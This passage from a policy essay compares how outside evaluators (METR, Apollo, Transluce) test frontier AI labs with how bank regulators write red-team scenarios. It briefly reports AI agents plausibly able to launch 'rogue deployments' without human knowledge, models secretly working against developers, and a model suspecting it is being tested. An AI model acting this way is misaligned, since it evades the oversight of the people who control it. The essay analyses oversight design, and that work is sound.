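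| Evaluator | Subject | What the evaluator may choose | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and how the safeguards work in practice | What to analyse and publish | Excluded information, and redactions on which Anthropic has the final say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its priorities, searches and experiments within that run | The assessment covers only that run |
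| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | How to test the claims | OpenAI selects the models and data, and must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Which extra access to request, and some tests of its own | OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models |
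| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | How to analyse the model with its own tools | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it freedom to write scenarios, but only within one training run. If the worst misbehaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR would have no mandate to look there. Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's tests capture deception and other misconduct, so it can identify missing scenarios even if it can't add them. It has also promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

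METR's earlier work shows how an outsider can correct a lab's list. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. According to 春夏冬, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the safeguards. They recommended red-teaming the company's whole monitoring system. They also wanted Anthropic to add a missing route to harm, in which AI undermines the company's decisions about safety.

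Both suggestions concern the threat scenario, and the review did not oblige Anthropic to adopt them. A European bank has less freedom because the authority must approve its choice of scenarios before the test begins.

METR has also applied its own scenario to several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to release its information. METR admits that needing good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including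 how hard it resisted redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first assessment of AI research at the company, gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Embedded staff could thus test a lab's reading of its own success criterion, but the public could not check much of the evidence.

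A committee of the British Parliament has proposed confidential disclosure as a way around this. After Anthropic refused to release the full report for commercial reasons, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might withhold secrets from publication. European bank authorities already see the scenarios that the public doesn't. OpenAI has agreed to a narrower arrangement, under which Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

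Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors altogether. He argues that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR does have some financial distance, since it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. But Wackenhut's experience suggests that testers and the people they test can also become too close in ways that don't involve money.

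### Attackers without a record

The bank tests work because the threat-intelligence provider can study records of real attacks. It could use the same records for an AI-assisted fraud scenario, but it would have much less evidence for a scenario about a novel pathogen or a model that attacks a software project without being asked to.

The European rules already allow at most one of the selected scenarios to describe a forward-looking, possibly fictional threat, and require the rest to be based on intelligence about real threats. In a test of a frontier model, most of the scenarios might have to be forward-looking. A second body would then have less evidence for checking the writer's work.

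Sinha and colleagues defend borrowing rules from cybersecurity on the grounds that attackers take the easiest route and don't care whether it runs through the model or the software around it. They are replying to critics who think AI differs so much from ordinary software that these rules would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. Their argument is persuasive for the bank's invoice-paying agent, which a criminal could attack by either route. It is less persuasive when nobody is attacking and the model misbehaves unprompted.

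They also note that the bank model is harder to copy because many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, while a bank can often fix a flaw with a small change to its code. A European test ends with a repair plan, but a lab might have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it with a weakness that it can only partly contain. The lab therefore has more reason to dispute the scenario that exposed the weakness.

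A propensity test must also be hidden from the model itself, rather than from the defenders as in a bank's test. Astra often suspected that it was being tested, and keeping the scenario secret from OpenAI's staff would not change that. A better reason for secrecy here is that it could stop a lab from training a model on something close to the test.

Even if a separate body wrote good scenarios, testers might not agree on how to measure the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing labs is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Her objection applies more strongly to setting success criteria than to choosing which harms to test for, since a public body can require a test for fraud before anyone agrees on the best way to score it.

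### Delay, leaks and staff

If a test had begun when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and taken as long as QuoIntelligence estimates, it would have ended between July and September 2027. AISI tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of 2026. A lab could fairly object that the European procedure would produce results about a model most customers no longer used.

Most of that delay is avoidable, because writers can produce most scenarios before the model is finished. The NRC reuses threats across inspections, and the Fed publishes its recession scenario months before the test results. A standing panel could likewise write scenarios for fraud or cyberattacks in advance and revise them after each serious incident. However, the panel would know less than the lab about new abilities.

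Each additional organisation is another place from which a scenario can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. To limit the damage from a leak, METR tells only the researchers involved about an unreleased model and uses codenames for it. Anthropic says it withholds the design of its models from evaluators because of the risk of leaks, since evaluators also work with its competitors.

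The labs' argument about information hazards is therefore stronger against a large panel than against a small one. Regulators can answer that plant security staff and NRC inspectors have shared a secret threat description for decades. That answer is reasonable, but a scenario can leak without anyone stealing it from abroad. At Y-12, an exercise was spoiled because someone had shown the guards the simulations.

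Finding enough people may be the hardest part. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, which comes to 24 months of work for one pilot at one lab. If a separate body had to write the scenarios, it would compete for the same few specialists. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, so even a qualified evaluator may not stay independent. (Goodfire reportedly declined.)

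Scenario writers and testers also need funding. European banks pay for their own tests. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, but thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet for this purpose. METR is discussing using its own money for some embedded work. A pooled fund would suit scenario writers particularly well, because no single lab could punish them for a scenario it disliked by hiring someone else.

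A regulator that did all this itself would face a different trade-off. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American compliance regimes, including nuclear security, to compare ways of protecting labs from theft and misuse. It concludes that government-enforced standards, backed by government penetration tests, would give the most protection but burden industry the most. Industry-led certification would be cheaper and probably more lenient. The paper is about securing labs, not red-teaming models, but the same trade-off probably applies to whoever writes the scenarios.

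Embedded evaluators could help solve the problem of scenario writers knowing too little about new models. A METR employee who saw a worrying ability during training at Anthropic could write a scenario for AISI to run, so neither would both write the scenario and run the test. The current contract makes this difficult, because Anthropic isolates the six embedded staff from the rest of METR and says the arrangement isn't a way for other organisations to obtain its information. Anthropic may soon have a chance to reconsider. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
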